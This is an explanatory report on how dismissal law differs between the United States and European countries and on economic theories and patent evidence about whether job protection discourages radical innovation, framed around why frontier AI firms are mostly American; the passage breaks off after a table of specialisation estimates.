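# Employment protection and national differences in frontier AI development

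## What is employment protection, and how does it differ between the United States and Europe?

Employment protection is the body of laws, court practice and bargaining duties that make it slow or costly for an employer to dismiss staff. Nearly every rich country has some. The United States has the least. Its default rule, at-will employment, lets an employer dismiss a worker at any time without giving a reason. In most of continental Europe, an employer needs a reason that a court would accept, and a company planning mass layoffs usually also has to consult or negotiate with workers' representatives.

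Economists have long studied how these rules affect hiring, wages and unemployment. A newer argument is that firms which cannot easily shrink a failed project will avoid the projects most likely to fail, and that this helps explain why the companies building the most capable AI systems are mostly American. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, called strict employment protection a "potential key reason" for continental Europe's lag in high technology. TUAC's *Employment Protection Works* (2026), a brief from the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, disputes this and attributes the lag to fragmented capital markets and weak venture funding.

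### The parts of employment protection

A country can be strict on one part of dismissal law and lax on another, so it helps to take the parts separately.

- Notice is the period between telling employees that they will lose their jobs and the day their employment ends. Georgieff (2026), in *Recent trends in employment protection legislation*, puts the OECD average at 1.3 months for someone with four years in the job.
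- Severance is a payment on departure. The average for the same person is 1.1 months' pay. Notice and severance together range from nothing in the United States to six months' pay in Türkiye, and both rise with years of service.
- Grounds for dismissal are the reasons that the law accepts, such as poor performance or a fall in orders.
- Collective-dismissal procedure is the set of extra steps that apply when a firm dismisses many people at about the same time. On average, OECD countries make a firm wait 30 days before it can give notice in a mass dismissal, against nine days for a single dismissal on economic grounds.
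- A works council is an elected body of employees with legal rights to be informed, consulted or asked for consent. German staff can elect one in a workplace of only five people.
- Courts decide whether a dismissal was fair, and can order compensation or give the employee the job back. In the median OECD country an employee has two months to bring a claim.

### Closing a 500-person division

Suppose a profitable software company with several thousand staff closes a division of 500 people because its product has failed. The average employee there has four years' service.

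In the United States, a company needs neither a reason nor anyone's approval to close a site and lay off its staff. The main federal constraint is the WARN Act of 1988 (the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act), which requires employers with 100 or more full-time staff to give employees, the state and the local government 60 days' written notice of a site closure or mass layoff. A company that skips the notice owes up to 60 days of pay and benefits, and some firms send people home at once and pay them for the two months. Federal law and most states require no severance, but since 2023 New Jersey has required a week's pay per year of service in mass layoffs. Large technology firms usually pay severance anyway. According to Works in Progress' *Why Europe doesn't have a Tesla* (2026), they do it to attract recruits and to get something in return, such as a non-disclosure agreement.

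At-will employment has limits. Discrimination law applies to every dismissal, and Autor, Donohue and Schwab, in *The Costs of Wrongful Discharge Laws*, describe how most state courts adopted one or more further exceptions over about three decades. Under the public policy exception, an employer may not dismiss someone for an act that the law requires or protects, such as serving on a jury or reporting a violation, which separate whistleblower statutes also protect. The implied contract exception binds an employer who has assured staff, in writing or aloud, that they will be dismissed only for good cause. A sentence in a personnel handbook can be enough. The good-faith exception forbids dismissals in bad faith, such as firing an employee just before her company stock vests.

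These exceptions would help few of the 500. An engineer whose stock was due the following week might have a case in a state with the good-faith exception, and so might someone with a written promise of job security in a state that recognises implied contracts, but the rest have no claim. The exceptions also have small effects overall. Autor and colleagues found that the implied contract exception lowered the share of people in work by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points, and that the other two had no robust effect on jobs or wages.

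In Germany, the same company would first have to negotiate with its works council, if the staff have elected one, over whether, when and how to close the division. The council cannot permanently block the closure, but it can insist on a social plan, a binding agreement on compensation for the people who lose their jobs. If the talks fail, a conciliation board with a neutral chair can impose a plan. Companies in their first four years, including start-ups, are exempt from an imposed plan.

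The people dismissed may not be the 500 in the failed division. The German Protection Against Dismissal Act bars a company from dismissing people for whom it has a suitable vacancy elsewhere. It also requires social selection, which means that among staff who do comparable work at the same site, the company must keep those with the strongest social claim, judged by age, length of service, dependants and disability. A 52-year-old engineer from the failed division who has three children can therefore displace a 28-year-old in a successful one. The company may keep people whose skills it particularly needs, but it has to justify each choice. It can dismiss severely disabled staff only with the consent of a public body, the Integration Office.

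At this scale the company also has to notify the Federal Employment Agency, and the dismissals ordinarily take effect at least a month later. Statutory notice ranges from four weeks for a recent hire to seven months for someone with 20 years of service. Each employee then has three weeks to sue. Georgieff notes that if the works council objected to an employee's dismissal, the employer must on request keep that employee on the job until the courts reach a final decision.

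German law entitles dismissed workers to 15 days' pay per year of service only if the employer offers it in the dismissal letter and the employee lets the deadline for suing pass. Works in Progress overstates this by describing the sum as a legal entitlement for dismissed workers. In practice, German severance comes mostly from social plans or from settlements with employees who could otherwise sue.

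In France, an employer can dismiss workers on economic grounds only for certain reasons, chiefly serious economic difficulties, technological change, a reorganisation necessary to keep the firm competitive, or the closure of the whole business. The failure of one product inside a profitable company may not qualify. When the tyre maker Continental cut its French workforce during the financial crisis, a court looked at the results of the worldwide group, found no economic justification, and ordered compensation for 680 people. A 2017 reform narrowed the test to the group's companies in the same line of business within France, so strong results abroad no longer prevent a company from justifying layoffs in France.

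Our imagined company would also have to draw up a job protection plan that includes offers of other posts, retraining and payments. French law requires such a plan from any firm with 50 or more staff that dismisses at least ten within 30 days. The works council discusses the plan in at least two meetings, and consultation on a closure this large can take up to four months. The regional labour authority, known as DREETS, must then approve the plan. Its officials check the procedure and the plan's contents but do not rule on the economic reason for the dismissals, which employees can still contest in the labour courts. Georgieff notes, however, that approval lowers the risk of later claims.

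A rough estimate by Yann Coatanlem and Olivier Coste, cited in Works in Progress, puts the cost of a restructuring at 7 months' salary per dismissed employee in the United States, 31 in Germany and 38 in France. Little of the difference comes from severance fixed by statute. The French legal minimum for an employee with four years' service is about one month's pay, and Germany has no general minimum. The expense comes mainly from bargaining with people who can delay or overturn a dismissal and can therefore ask for money to let it go ahead.

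The company could have avoided only part of this by staffing the project with fixed-term contracts, which end on their date at little cost. France generally allows them only for temporary needs, such as a surge in work, and mostly caps them at 18 months. Germany allows them for up to two years without a stated reason, or up to four in a newly founded firm. American employers have little need for fixed-term contracts.

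### The OECD index

Researchers who compare countries mostly rely on an index that the OECD has published since the 1990s. It scores the rules for dismissing permanent staff from 0 (least restrictive) to 6 (most restrictive). Individual dismissals count for five sevenths of the total and collective dismissals for two sevenths. Each of those is in turn an average of four categories:

- the procedure before notice,
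- notice and severance pay,
- the definition of unfair dismissal and the penalties for it,
- how readily employees can enforce their rights.

*It is easier to fire and hire workers in the US* (2024), a chart from the investment firm Apollo, ranks 40 countries on the overall index, using the OECD data available at the time. All the scores are below 3.5. The countries most relevant here rank as follows.

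| Country | Place among 40, strictest first |
|---|---|
| France | 9th |
| Germany | 21st, slightly above the OECD average |
| Denmark | 31st |
| United Kingdom | 33rd |
| Switzerland | 39th |
| United States | 40th |
| China | not ranked |

The OECD has since updated the index to the rules in force on 1 January 2025. Georgieff reports large changes for permanent staff in only four countries, with protection rising in Austria, New Zealand and Portugal and falling in Greece. The order of the six countries in the table should therefore still hold. However, the British score will soon be out of date, because it reflects a two-year wait before employees can claim unfair dismissal, which Parliament cut to six months at the end of 2025 (Reason, 2026).

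China has no current score because the update covers 36 OECD members and China is not one. Its law is still far from at-will employment. The Labour Contract Law of 2008 lists the permitted grounds for dismissal and generally requires a month's pay in severance for each year of service.

Employment protection varies within Europe, and Denmark and Switzerland are closer to the United States than to France. Switzerland requires no severance pay, and Denmark combines easy dismissal with generous unemployment benefits and retraining, an arrangement known as flexicurity.

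The index is limited because OECD staff compile it from legal texts (statutes, court rulings and collective agreements), with help from national officials. Silicon Continent, a newsletter on the European economy, objects that nobody collects data from companies on how the rules work in practice, partly because companies do not want to reveal how they bargain. The scores also leave out how long court cases take, how easily workers can get to court, and agreements made within a single firm. Such agreements can matter more than the statute. Volkswagen, for example, promised its German factory workers in 1994 that it would not dismiss them, and in 2024 it agreed to rule out compulsory redundancies until 2030.

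The index also does not fully capture large closures. Its collective part averages the rules for dismissing 10, 45 and 120 people in firms of at most 350, so it does not score a 500-person closure. In the scoring scale that Georgieff sets out, a duty to agree a social plan adds one point to one sub-item, however much the plan costs.

Some of the index's results are odd. The United States scores high on enforcement because an employee with an implied contract has four years to sue in California and six in New York, although very few dismissed Americans have such a contract. I would trust the index to distinguish France from the United States, but not Germany from Slovenia. It also doesn't explain why Germany, which ranks near the middle, has restructuring costs anywhere near the estimate above.

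### Innovation, frontier AI and safety culture

Griffith and Macartney (2010), in *Employment Protection Legislation, Multinational Firms and Innovation*, distinguish two types of innovation by their effect on the workforce. Incremental innovation gradually improves an existing product or process with the firm's existing workforce. For example, the 2025 Volkswagen Polo has the same basic powertrain as the 1975 model, but it accelerates twice as fast and is a third more fuel-efficient. Radical innovation departs from existing technology and makes many existing skills obsolete, so the firm needs different people. When a carmaker switches to electric cars, knowing how to refine a piston engine is of little use, while battery chemistry and software become important.

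Other economists define radical innovation by its higher risk of failure. Griffith and Macartney think that definition suits small firms better, while their own suits large established ones. Under Griffith and Macartney's definition, a firm pays dismissal costs when the innovation succeeds and its existing staff no longer fit, while under the other it pays them when the project fails, as in the 500-person closure.

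Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it came out in March 2023, but it no longer is.

Safety culture means the habits and incentives in an organisation that determine whether people notice dangers, report them and act on them. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is a standard example of safety culture failing. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that the rubber seals might not hold in cold weather. Their managers first backed them, but reversed their position under pressure from NASA. The seals failed and seven people died.

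Those engineers spoke up, and it did not help. But many people in their position say nothing, and fear for their jobs is an obvious reason. An engineer whose employer can dismiss her tomorrow without explanation risks more by objecting than one whose employer would have to prove its grounds in court. So the rules that make a failed project expensive to close might also make the people working on it more willing to say it is dangerous. Two empirical questions remain: whether job protection slows radical innovation, and whether it helps staff speak up about danger.

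## Why might job protection change the kind of innovation firms pursue?

Most economists who have modelled this question expect job protection to steer firms towards incremental innovation, though one group expects protected employees to take on riskier work. Those in the majority give different reasons, which lead to different predictions about which laws, firms and industries should show an effect. If firms avoid risky projects because layoffs after a failure are expensive, cheaper layoffs would encourage such projects even if nothing else changed. But cheaper layoffs might do little if dismissal law affects innovation only in combination with a country's banks, schools and unions.

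### Institutions that reinforce one another

The best-known account comes from the political economists Hall and Soskice, in their introduction to *Varieties of Capitalism* (2001). They classify rich countries by how firms get investors, trained workers, suppliers and rivals to cooperate with them. Firms in liberal market economies, such as the United States and Britain, rely mostly on competitive markets and formal contracts, while firms in coordinated market economies, such as Germany and Japan, depend more on long-term relationships.

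Dismissal law is one part of each system, and Hall and Soskice argue that the parts support each other. A German machine-tool maker, for example, might rely on its workers to keep finding small improvements to its products. Those workers need years to learn the firm's machines, and much of what they learn is useless elsewhere, so they will only make the effort if they expect to stay. A works council with authority over layoffs gives them a reason to expect that. The firm worries that a rival will poach them once they are trained, but industry-wide wage agreements make poaching harder because rivals pay similar wages for similar skills.

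Keeping skilled staff through a recession is expensive, so the firm also needs investors who will wait for returns. According to Hall and Soskice, German investors could wait because they belonged to the same networks as the firm. Through suppliers, customers, shared shareholdings and industry associations, they could find out how a company was doing without relying on its latest profits.

American institutions also reinforce one another. Shareholders there rely mainly on what a company publishes, and a fall in the share price can attract a hostile takeover, so managers need to be able to cut costs quickly, which at-will employment allows. Workers who could lose their jobs at any time have reason to learn general skills that they can take to another employer. Engineers change jobs often and carry technical knowledge from firm to firm, whereas German companies share it more through joint research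 and common standards.

Hall and Soskice illustrate the difference with a study of how exporters reacted when a stronger currency made their goods more expensive abroad. British firms passed the increase on to customers and accepted lower sales, because they had to protect their profits and could lay people off if sales fell. German firms held their prices to keep their customers and accepted lower profits, because they had patient investors and could not easily lay people off.

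On this account, a radical innovation is any substantial shift in product lines, entirely new good or major change to the production process, whether or not it makes old skills obsolete. Coordinated economies make incremental innovation easy because their workers are skilled, have some freedom in how they do their jobs, and feel secure enough to suggest changes that might affect their own position.

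Radical innovation is easier in a liberal economy. A firm that wants an entirely new product line can hire people with the right expertise, knowing that it can let them go if the line loses money. It can buy another company to get its technology, and its chief executive can impose the new strategy without first winning over a works council. Scientists with an idea can seek venture capital. In a coordinated economy, everyone with a say in the decision considers what a reorganisation would do to their own place in the company, and long job tenures make it hard to bring in many new people at once.

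Hall and Soskice expect countries to specialise, with liberal economies doing well in biotechnology, semiconductors and software, and coordinated economies in machine tools, engines and consumer durables. They do not think either system is better overall, and in the growth figures they present, both kinds of country have done reasonably well since the 1960s.

Under this theory, the effects of dismissal law are hard to separate from those of the institutions around it. If dismissal law and these institutions depend on each other, a German government that only made dismissal easier might weaken workers' reasons to learn firm-specific skills without creating the stock market, venture funds or university system that American firms use instead. The theory also leaves a good part of the rich world unclassified, since Hall and Soskice put 16 countries into one type or the other but place France,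 Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece and Turkey in an ambiguous position between them.

### When failure is expensive

A simpler argument relies only on dismissal costs. Saint-Paul (1997), in *Employment protection, international specialization, and innovation*, starts from the observation that new products are more likely to disappear than old ones. There is established demand for washing machines, for example, while large laser discs soon vanished from the market. When a product disappears, its maker has to dismiss the people who made it, so an employer who anticipates this will count the possible cost of dismissal as part of the cost of employing them.

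Write w for the yearly wage, F for the cost of dismissing someone as a multiple of that wage, and h for the chance that the product disappears this year. The true cost of a worker is then

w × (1 + h × F)

Suppose dismissal costs a year's pay, so F is 1. A worker then costs on average 20% more than the wage if the product is new and has a 20% chance of disappearing each year, but only 2% more if it is established and has a 2% chance. Where dismissal is free, both workers cost just the wage. Strict protection therefore acts like a tax that is heavier on new products.

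Lower wages offset part of the cost of job protection. In Saint-Paul's model, wages fall until everyone has a job, and if every product were equally risky, protection would lower wages without changing what the country makes. Protection changes what a country makes only because some products are riskier than others.

International trade enlarges the effect. A country with strict job protection and lower wages can produce mature goods more cheaply than a country with flexible rules, but not new ones. If its wages are a tenth lower and dismissal costs a year's pay, it has a cost advantage in products with less than about an 11% chance of disappearing from the market each year. Products are first made in the flexible country, and production moves to the strict one as they age.

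In Saint-Paul's model, research follows production. Primary innovation creates new goods, while secondary innovation makes existing goods cheaper to produce. The maker of a new good can lose its market if demand disappears or if a rival finds a cheaper way to make the same thing. A firm that makes the cheaper version faces only the first risk, because Saint-Paul assumes for simplicity that each good can be improved only once. Inventors are therefore more likely to have to dismiss staff, so invention is always less profitable, relative to improvement, in the country with stricter job protection.

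In Saint-Paul's formula, dismissal costs of a year's pay can make the payoff from invention relative to improvement about a third lower than in a country with free dismissal. This assumes a 5% yearly chance that demand disappears, a 15% chance that a rival makes a cheaper version, and customers who buy 4% less for each 1% rise in price. His example of secondary innovation is the French tyre maker Michelin, a world leader that innovates constantly but always on a well-defined product with steady demand.

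Countries with strict job protection do not necessarily do less research overall. In an earlier version of the model, Saint-Paul found that firing costs in an economy without trade need not reduce research spending, and that the effect depends on whether research is riskier than production. Once countries trade, a reduction becomes much more likely.

Saint-Paul considers the objection that Japan had secure jobs and also a strong high-technology industry. He replies that lifetime employment there was a custom of large corporate groups rather than a legal duty, and that those groups could move people between businesses more freely than a French company could. This is a fair answer, and it suggests that the ease of redeploying staff matters as well as the ease of dismissing them.

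The other objection is that small research firms are often exempt from the strictest rules. Saint-Paul answers that founders of such firms hope to sell to a large company, and that large companies in countries with strict rules will pay less for a risky business. A venture capitalist who commented on Silicon Continent's version of the argument doubted that dismissal costs matter much to venture funds. Limited liability caps the loss when a start-up fails, and a fund earns its returns from a few large successes. If both are right, dismissal costs fall mainly on established companies and affect start-ups by lowering the price that buyers offer.

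Saint-Paul's model also does not explain why Europe fell further behind the United States while its dismissal laws barely changed. *Employment Protection, Technology Choice, and Worker Allocation* (Bartelsman, Gautier and de Wind, 2011) offers an explanation. In its model, firms choose between a safe technology, in which every job produces the same amount, and a risky one, in which a job's output changes at random about every seven months.

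A firm using the risky technology keeps a worker whose output turns out high and can pay to dismiss one whose output turns out low. Because the right to dismiss limits the firm's losses while its possible gains have no upper limit, a firm that can dismiss cheaply prefers more variable outcomes. Expensive dismissal removes much of the benefit of that variability.

The model is calibrated to American data, which gives a dismissal cost of a little over one month of a worker's output. A cost of three months represents the more flexible European countries, and seven months represents the strictest. At the American cost, a firm dismisses a worker whose output falls below about 27% of what a safe job produces. At three months, the firm waits until output is about zero. At seven, it would keep a worker whose work loses money, because dismissal would cost even more and output might improve. As the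 dismissal cost rises, monthly dismissals for poor results in the risky sector fall from 0.8% of jobs to 0.2%, and then to almost none.

In these simulations, dismissal costs lower productivity because fewer firms choose the risky technology, and those that do hold on to unproductive jobs. The losses grow with risk: when the risky technology's outcomes were made 50% more variable, to imitate the arrival of modern information technology, the dismissal cost shifted many more jobs into the safe sector. A law that does little harm in quiet times can therefore do a lot during a technological upheaval, which is the paper's explanation for why Europe fell behind from the mid-1990s. Total employment, however, rises slightly in the high-risk simulations as dismissal becomes more expensive.

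These simulations show what would follow if the model were right. One important simplification here is that workers in the model have no influence on whether a technology succeeds.

### When success makes the staff redundant

Griffith and Macartney's model allows job protection to affect the kind of innovation firms pursue. In the model, a firm pays for dismissals when a radical project succeeds, which is consistent with their definition of radical innovation.

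Events in the model happen in this order:

1. The firm chooses an incremental or a radical project and decides how much to invest in it. The investment sets the probability of success. An incremental success multiplies productivity by γ, and a radical one by γ². If γ is 1.2, for instance, the gains are 20% and 44%.
2. Production workers decide how much effort to put into making the technology work well. The firm cannot observe this effort, so it cannot pay for it directly, but workers who keep their jobs receive a share of the profits.
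3. Demand may fall, and the firm may then dismiss some people. High dismissal costs make it less likely to do so. Workers know this in advance and put in more effort, because they are more likely to be there when the profits arrive.
4. A firm that has succeeded with a radical project dismisses its production workers, pays a cost φ for each, and hires replacements with the right skills.

In an incremental project, the amount of innovation that is best for the firm is

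μ(incremental) = (1 − β) × δ × (γ − 1/γ) × Z

Here β is the workers' share of the profits, so 1 − β is the firm's share. δ measures how profitable the market is, and Z is the contribution of workers' effort. The term γ − 1/γ is the gain from success, adjusted for the higher cost of bigger improvements. Higher dismissal costs raise Z and affect no other term. In this model, protection always increases incremental innovation.

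For a radical project, the amount is

μ(radical) = [(1 − β) × δ × (γ² − 1/γ²) − φk/γ²] × Z

The gain from success is larger, but the firm must subtract the cost of replacing its staff. In that last term, k reflects how many workers the firm employs for its level of output. Protection now has opposing effects, because it raises Z, as before, but also raises φ, which shrinks everything inside the brackets.

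The second effect can quickly dominate as dismissal costs rise. In one example, workers receive half the profits, γ is 1.2, and the paper's other standard values apply. If dismissal is free, the firm invests about twice as much in a radical project as in an incremental one. The two amounts are equal once dismissing a worker costs about 27% of the lowest wage that person would accept. At about 54%, the firm stops investing in radical innovation.

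Griffith and Macartney also work out when the benefit from workers' effort could outweigh the cost of replacing them. With a 10% chance of a fall in demand, any dismissal cost reduces radical innovation unless an incremental success raises productivity by more than about 82% and a radical success raises it by more than about 232%. If the incremental gain is between 82% and 97%, a small dismissal cost increases radical innovation but a larger one reduces it.

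Gains like these are far larger than what people usually call incremental. The Volkswagen Polo, for example, took fifty years to become a third more fuel-efficient. The threshold depends on the chance that demand will fall, because job security is worth more to workers who might otherwise lose their jobs. Doubling that chance to 20% in the model's formula lowers the threshold to about 57%, which is still a very large gain. The conclusion that protection discourages radical innovation therefore seems fairly safe within the model.

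It is less certain how well the model describes real firms. Protection can also shelter people who do little work, which would lower Z. Griffith and Macartney acknowledge this but argue, following the economists Tito Boeri and Juan Jimeno, that large firms find it hard to monitor staff anyway, so the benefit of security should outweigh this effect in those firms. Their argument also requires firms to produce in the same country where they innovate. A company that invents in one country and manufactures in another could have its research staff under one set of laws and its redundant workers under another.

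In this model, production workers work harder and lose their jobs when the new technology succeeds. The model does not include choices made by the researchers who develop the technology.

### When the employer is the danger

*Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation* (Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, 2012) presents a theory centred on the employee's choices. It begins with a lawsuit that two video-game developers, Jason West and Vince Zampella, brought against the publisher Activision in March 2010. Their studio had just made *Modern Warfare 2*, which had brought in more than $1 billion, and they alleged that Activision fired them weeks before it was due to pay their royalties. Activision countersued, accusing them of threatening to stop production and of talking to its closest competitor.

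Economists call this kind of conflict hold-up. After one side's work succeeds, the other uses its position to demand a larger share. An employee who expects this has less reason to try hard.

In the model, a firm chooses a routine or an innovative project, and an employee chooses how much effort to put in. More effort makes success more likely. Success pays A and failure pays a smaller amount, a. Once the result is known, the firm can threaten to dismiss the employee and finish the project with a replacement. The replacement would be less capable, so the firm would earn only a fraction b of the payoff. A dismissed employee can sue and has a probability q of winning a fraction c of the payoff as damages.

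The firm and the employee then bargain, each knowing what would happen if they fell out. The employee ends up with a share of ½(1 − b) + qc, and so chooses an effort of

[½(1 − b) + qc] × (A − a)

The effort that is best for both sides together would be A − a. Suppose a replacement could secure 60% of the payoff. With at-will employment, the employee can never win in court, so q is zero, their share is 20%, and effort is a fifth of the ideal. If the employee has an even chance of winning damages worth half the payoff, their share rises to 45% and effort rises to nearly half the ideal.

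The law raises effort on both innovative and routine projects, but it does so less on routine ones because the difference between success and failure is smaller there. As the law gets stricter, innovative projects gain more value than routine ones, and at some point the firm switches to them. Giving up a larger share of the profits does not deter the firm, because the model assumes a competitive labour market in which people accept lower starting pay in return for a better deal later.

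The paper argues that a contractual promise not to do this would not be enough, because nobody can describe in advance everything that might happen in an innovative project, and the two sides would renegotiate any promise anyway. It also cites a study of large American companies between 1980 and 1994, in which 55% had severance agreements for top managers but only 7% had them for other staff, and those covered only events such as a takeover.

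Very heavy damages would reverse the result. Above a limit of c = ½(1 + b), which is 80% of the payoff in the example above, stricter law makes innovative projects less attractive than routine ones. At that limit, an employee certain to win in court would take the entire payoff.

This theory is about dismissing someone whose work has succeeded, while Saint-Paul's is about dismissing people whose product has failed. In the model of Acharya and colleagues, the employee is always more productive than a replacement, so the firm threatens dismissal but never wants to carry it out. The model doesn't cover closing a 500-person division that has no future. A country could therefore forbid firings meant to avoid paying employees and still let firms close failed projects cheaply. American states with a good-faith exception do roughly this.

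*Labor Laws and Innovation* (Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, 2010) compares a drug company that tries to invent a medicine with one that makes a generic copy of an existing medicine. Inventing is riskier, and when it fails, the firm cannot tell whether the scientist was unlucky or did not work hard enough. Either way, replacing the scientist will often be in the firm's interest. The paper argues that scientists who foresee this will prefer the safer project or put less effort into the risky one. A law that makes dismissal difficult works as a promise not to replace scientists after a failure, which the firm could not credibly make by itself.

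According to Acharya and colleagues, the economist Gustavo Manso concluded in 2011 that the best contract for encouraging innovation tolerates and even rewards early failure, but that a firm may find it too expensive to promise never to dismiss people.

This argument and Saint-Paul's can both be true of the same failed project. Bartelsman and colleagues explain in a footnote that their paper is about a firm's decision to invest in risky technology, while the other paper is about how much effort workers choose to put into creating knowledge. Which matters more should depend on how much employees would lose if dismissed. An engineer who could find an equally good job within a month would lose little, so protection would increase her effort only slightly, while the firm would still bear the full cost of closing her project.

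### Can lower wages cancel out severance?

The discussion so far has mostly treated dismissal costs as money that does not go to workers. Saint-Paul models them as a tax paid to the government, and Griffith and Macartney model them as bureaucracy. But much of what European companies spend on restructuring does go to workers, which changes the analysis.

Job protection can discourage risky projects when the cost of a dismissal doesn't go to the employee, for a reason the economist Edward Lazear set out in 1990. Suppose an employee would receive €20,000 if the firm dismissed her, and there is a 5% chance of that each year. The promise is worth about €1,000 a year to her, so she should accept a salary that much lower. The firm saves €1,000 in wages and expects to pay €1,000 more in severance, so its costs stay the same and it has no reason to avoid risky projects. If the €20,000 goes on lawyers,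 delays and paperwork instead, she receives nothing and will not accept a lower salary, so the firm bears the whole cost.

Griffith and Macartney rely on this distinction when they model dismissal costs as bureaucracy, and they discuss an important exception from the economists Jan Haaland and Ian Wooton. If unions and employers set wages for a whole industry, wages fall by an amount that reflects the industry's average risk of dismissal. For example, if severance is €20,000 and the average firm has a 5% chance of dismissing a given worker each year, wages fall by €1,000. A risky firm with a 25% chance that outsiders cannot see gets the same €1,000 reduction but expects to pay €5,000 a year in severance for each worker. It is €4,000 worse off per worker and would do better in a country with low severance.

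Hall and Soskice describe this kind of industry-wide bargaining in Germany. So a country that combines generous severance with industry-wide wages would discourage risky firms even if workers received every euro of the severance.

The offset may be incomplete for other reasons too. A firm that agreed salaries years ago cannot lower them when the law becomes stricter, and employees might not give much weight to a payment they do not expect to need. Even so, by Lazear's argument, part of the estimated 31 months' salary in Germany and 38 in France probably comes back to employers as lower wages, so these estimates should not be read as pure losses. Employers do not recover the time that managers and lawyers spend on a closure, or the loss when social selection obliges a firm to keep the less suitable of two engineers.

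### Telling the theories apart

Griffith and Macartney admit that their results, which come from multinational firms' patents, fit Saint-Paul's model and Hall and Soskice's theory as well as their own. Better tests would look at cases where the theories predict different outcomes.

Denmark and Switzerland help separate the effect of dismissal costs from that of other institutions. Hall and Soskice count both as coordinated economies, so they should specialise in incremental innovation. But both make dismissal relatively easy, so on Saint-Paul's reasoning they should lean towards new products. A change in one country's dismissal law is also useful, because dismissal costs change while banks, schools and unions stay much the same.

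The two explanations differ on when costly dismissals happen. If Saint-Paul is right, they follow failures, and protection should matter most in industries where products often fail. If Griffith and Macartney are right, they follow successes, and protection should matter most where new technology makes old skills useless. Many industries have both features, which is one reason the explanations are hard to separate.

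The table gives the expected effect of stricter protection under each theory.

| Theory | Total innovation | Incremental | Radical | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and Soskice: institutions reinforce one another | No clear change | More | Less | Changing dismissal law alone has little effect |
| Saint-Paul: failure is expensive | Unclear without trade, probably less with it | More | Less | The effect is largest for products likely to fail |
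| Bartelsman and colleagues: dismissal limits losses | Not modelled, but productivity falls | Not modelled, but safe technology usually gains | Less | The effect grows when a new technology makes results more variable |
| Griffith and Macartney: success replaces workers | More | More | Less, except with very large gains | Firms replace staff after successful innovations |
| Acharya and colleagues: protection prevents hold-up | More | A little more effort, but firms may switch away | More | Rules against bad-faith dismissal increase risky projects |
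| Lazear: wages offset severance | No change if workers receive the money and wages adjust | No change | No change | Severance has less effect than red tape of the same cost |

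## Do countries with weaker job protection produce more radical innovation?

The United States has the weakest job protection of any rich country and specialises in fields such as biotechnology and semiconductors, where technology changes quickly. Other countries with weak protection provide mixed evidence. They specialise in high-technology fields more than Germany does, but their inventions within a given field are not consistently more radical than those from countries with stricter rules.

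Most of the evidence comes from tests of Hall and Soskice's prediction that liberal market economies specialise in radical innovation and coordinated ones in incremental innovation. These tests rely heavily on patents and mostly compare types of country instead of measuring dismissal law.

### Germany and the United States

Hall and Soskice tested their prediction with European Patent Office data from 1983–84 and 1993–94. They sorted patents into thirty technology classes and compared each class's share of a country's patents with that class's share of patents worldwide. If machine tools made up 6% of German patents and 4% of the world's, for example, Germany would score two percentage points above average.

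Germany and the United States had nearly opposite patent specializations. German inventors patented disproportionately in mechanical engineering, transport, machine tools and consumer durables, while Americans did so in medical engineering, biotechnology, semiconductors and telecommunications. The pattern changed little over the ten years.

This fits the theory, but it is a weak test. Germany and the United States are only two of the 16 countries that Hall and Soskice classify. Part of the contrast is also arithmetic. The two countries hold a large share of European patents, so when one is well above the world average in a field, it raises that average and makes the other more likely to fall below it.

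The measure also wrongly treats every patent in a field as equally radical, so a minor adjustment to a known drug counts as radical innovation and a completely new kind of engine counts as incremental.

### Adding the other countries

Taylor's *Empirical Evidence Against Varieties of Capitalism's Theory of Technological Innovation* (2004) extended the comparison to six liberal economies (Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand and the United States) and ten coordinated ones, using patents from 1963 to 1999. He concluded that the data do not support the prediction.

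Lorenz's *Do Labour Markets and Educational and Training Systems Shape Innovation Style?* describes some of the mismatches with the theory. In 1983–84, one of the periods Hall and Soskice had used, the liberal economies were more specialised than the coordinated ones in three fields classed as incremental: mechanical elements, basic materials and polymers. The coordinated economies were more specialised in two fields classed as radical, new materials and audiovisual technology.

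The apparent advantage of the six liberal economies came largely from the United States, which was far more specialised in radical fields than the other five. When Taylor removed it from the group, the theory explained much less of the international pattern.

### Radicalness within an industry

A better measure would separate radical patents from incremental ones in the same field. The usual method, which Manuel Trajtenberg introduced in 1990, counts how often later patents cite an earlier one. A patent that many others cite has probably influenced what came after it. *The NBER Patent Citation Data File* (Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg, 2001) describes a database that made these counts widely available for about thirty years of American patents.

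Akkermans, Castaldi and Los (2009), in *Do 'liberal market economies' really innovate more radically than 'coordinated market economies'?*, used that database to compare countries industry by industry. Apart from the United States and Ireland, liberal economies did not systematically specialise in radical innovation. Ireland's result may be partly due to the American technology and drug companies operating there. In four of the eight industries examined in detail, coordinated economies tended to innovate more radically than liberal ones.

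In an earlier version of the paper, Akkermans and colleagues (2007) rejected Hall and Soskice's hypothesis outright. In the published version, they used more measures of radicalness and rejected the hypothesis only as a general rule. They found support for it in a substantial number of industries and on one important measure.

The most detailed later test comes from Meelen, Herrmann and Faber (2017), in *Disentangling patterns of economic, technological and innovative specialization of Western economies*. They argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because "specialisation" can mean three different things, and they measured each one separately:

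- what a country exports,
- the fields in which it patents,
- how many of its patents within a field are radical, meaning among the 10% that later patents cite most.

The sample covers 15 countries and ten manufacturing industries in 1991–98 and 2000–07. Five are high-tech industries, including pharmaceuticals, aircraft and computing machinery, and five are medium-high-tech, including cars, chemicals and machinery.

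Meelen and colleagues also split the coordinated economies into those that had kept their institutions largely stable (Germany, Austria, Belgium, Norway, Switzerland and Japan) and those that had liberalised some of them (Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden). They adjusted separately for the United States, which prevents it from driving the results for the other liberal economies.

The table converts their estimates for high-tech industries into percentages. Each figure compares a coordinated economy with a liberal one that matches the sample average, after adjusting for income, globalisation and the American exception. An asterisk marks differences that are unlikely to be due to chance.

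| Measure, high-tech industries | Stable coordinated, 1991–98 | Stable coordinated, 2000–07 | Liberalised coordinated, 1991–98 | Liberalised coordinated, 2000–07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of exports | 2% higher | 14% lower | 4% lower | 14% lower |
| Share of patents | 33% lower* | 26% lower* | 26% lower | 19% lower |
| Share of patents that are radical | 32% lower* | 12% lower | 4% lower | 24% higher* |

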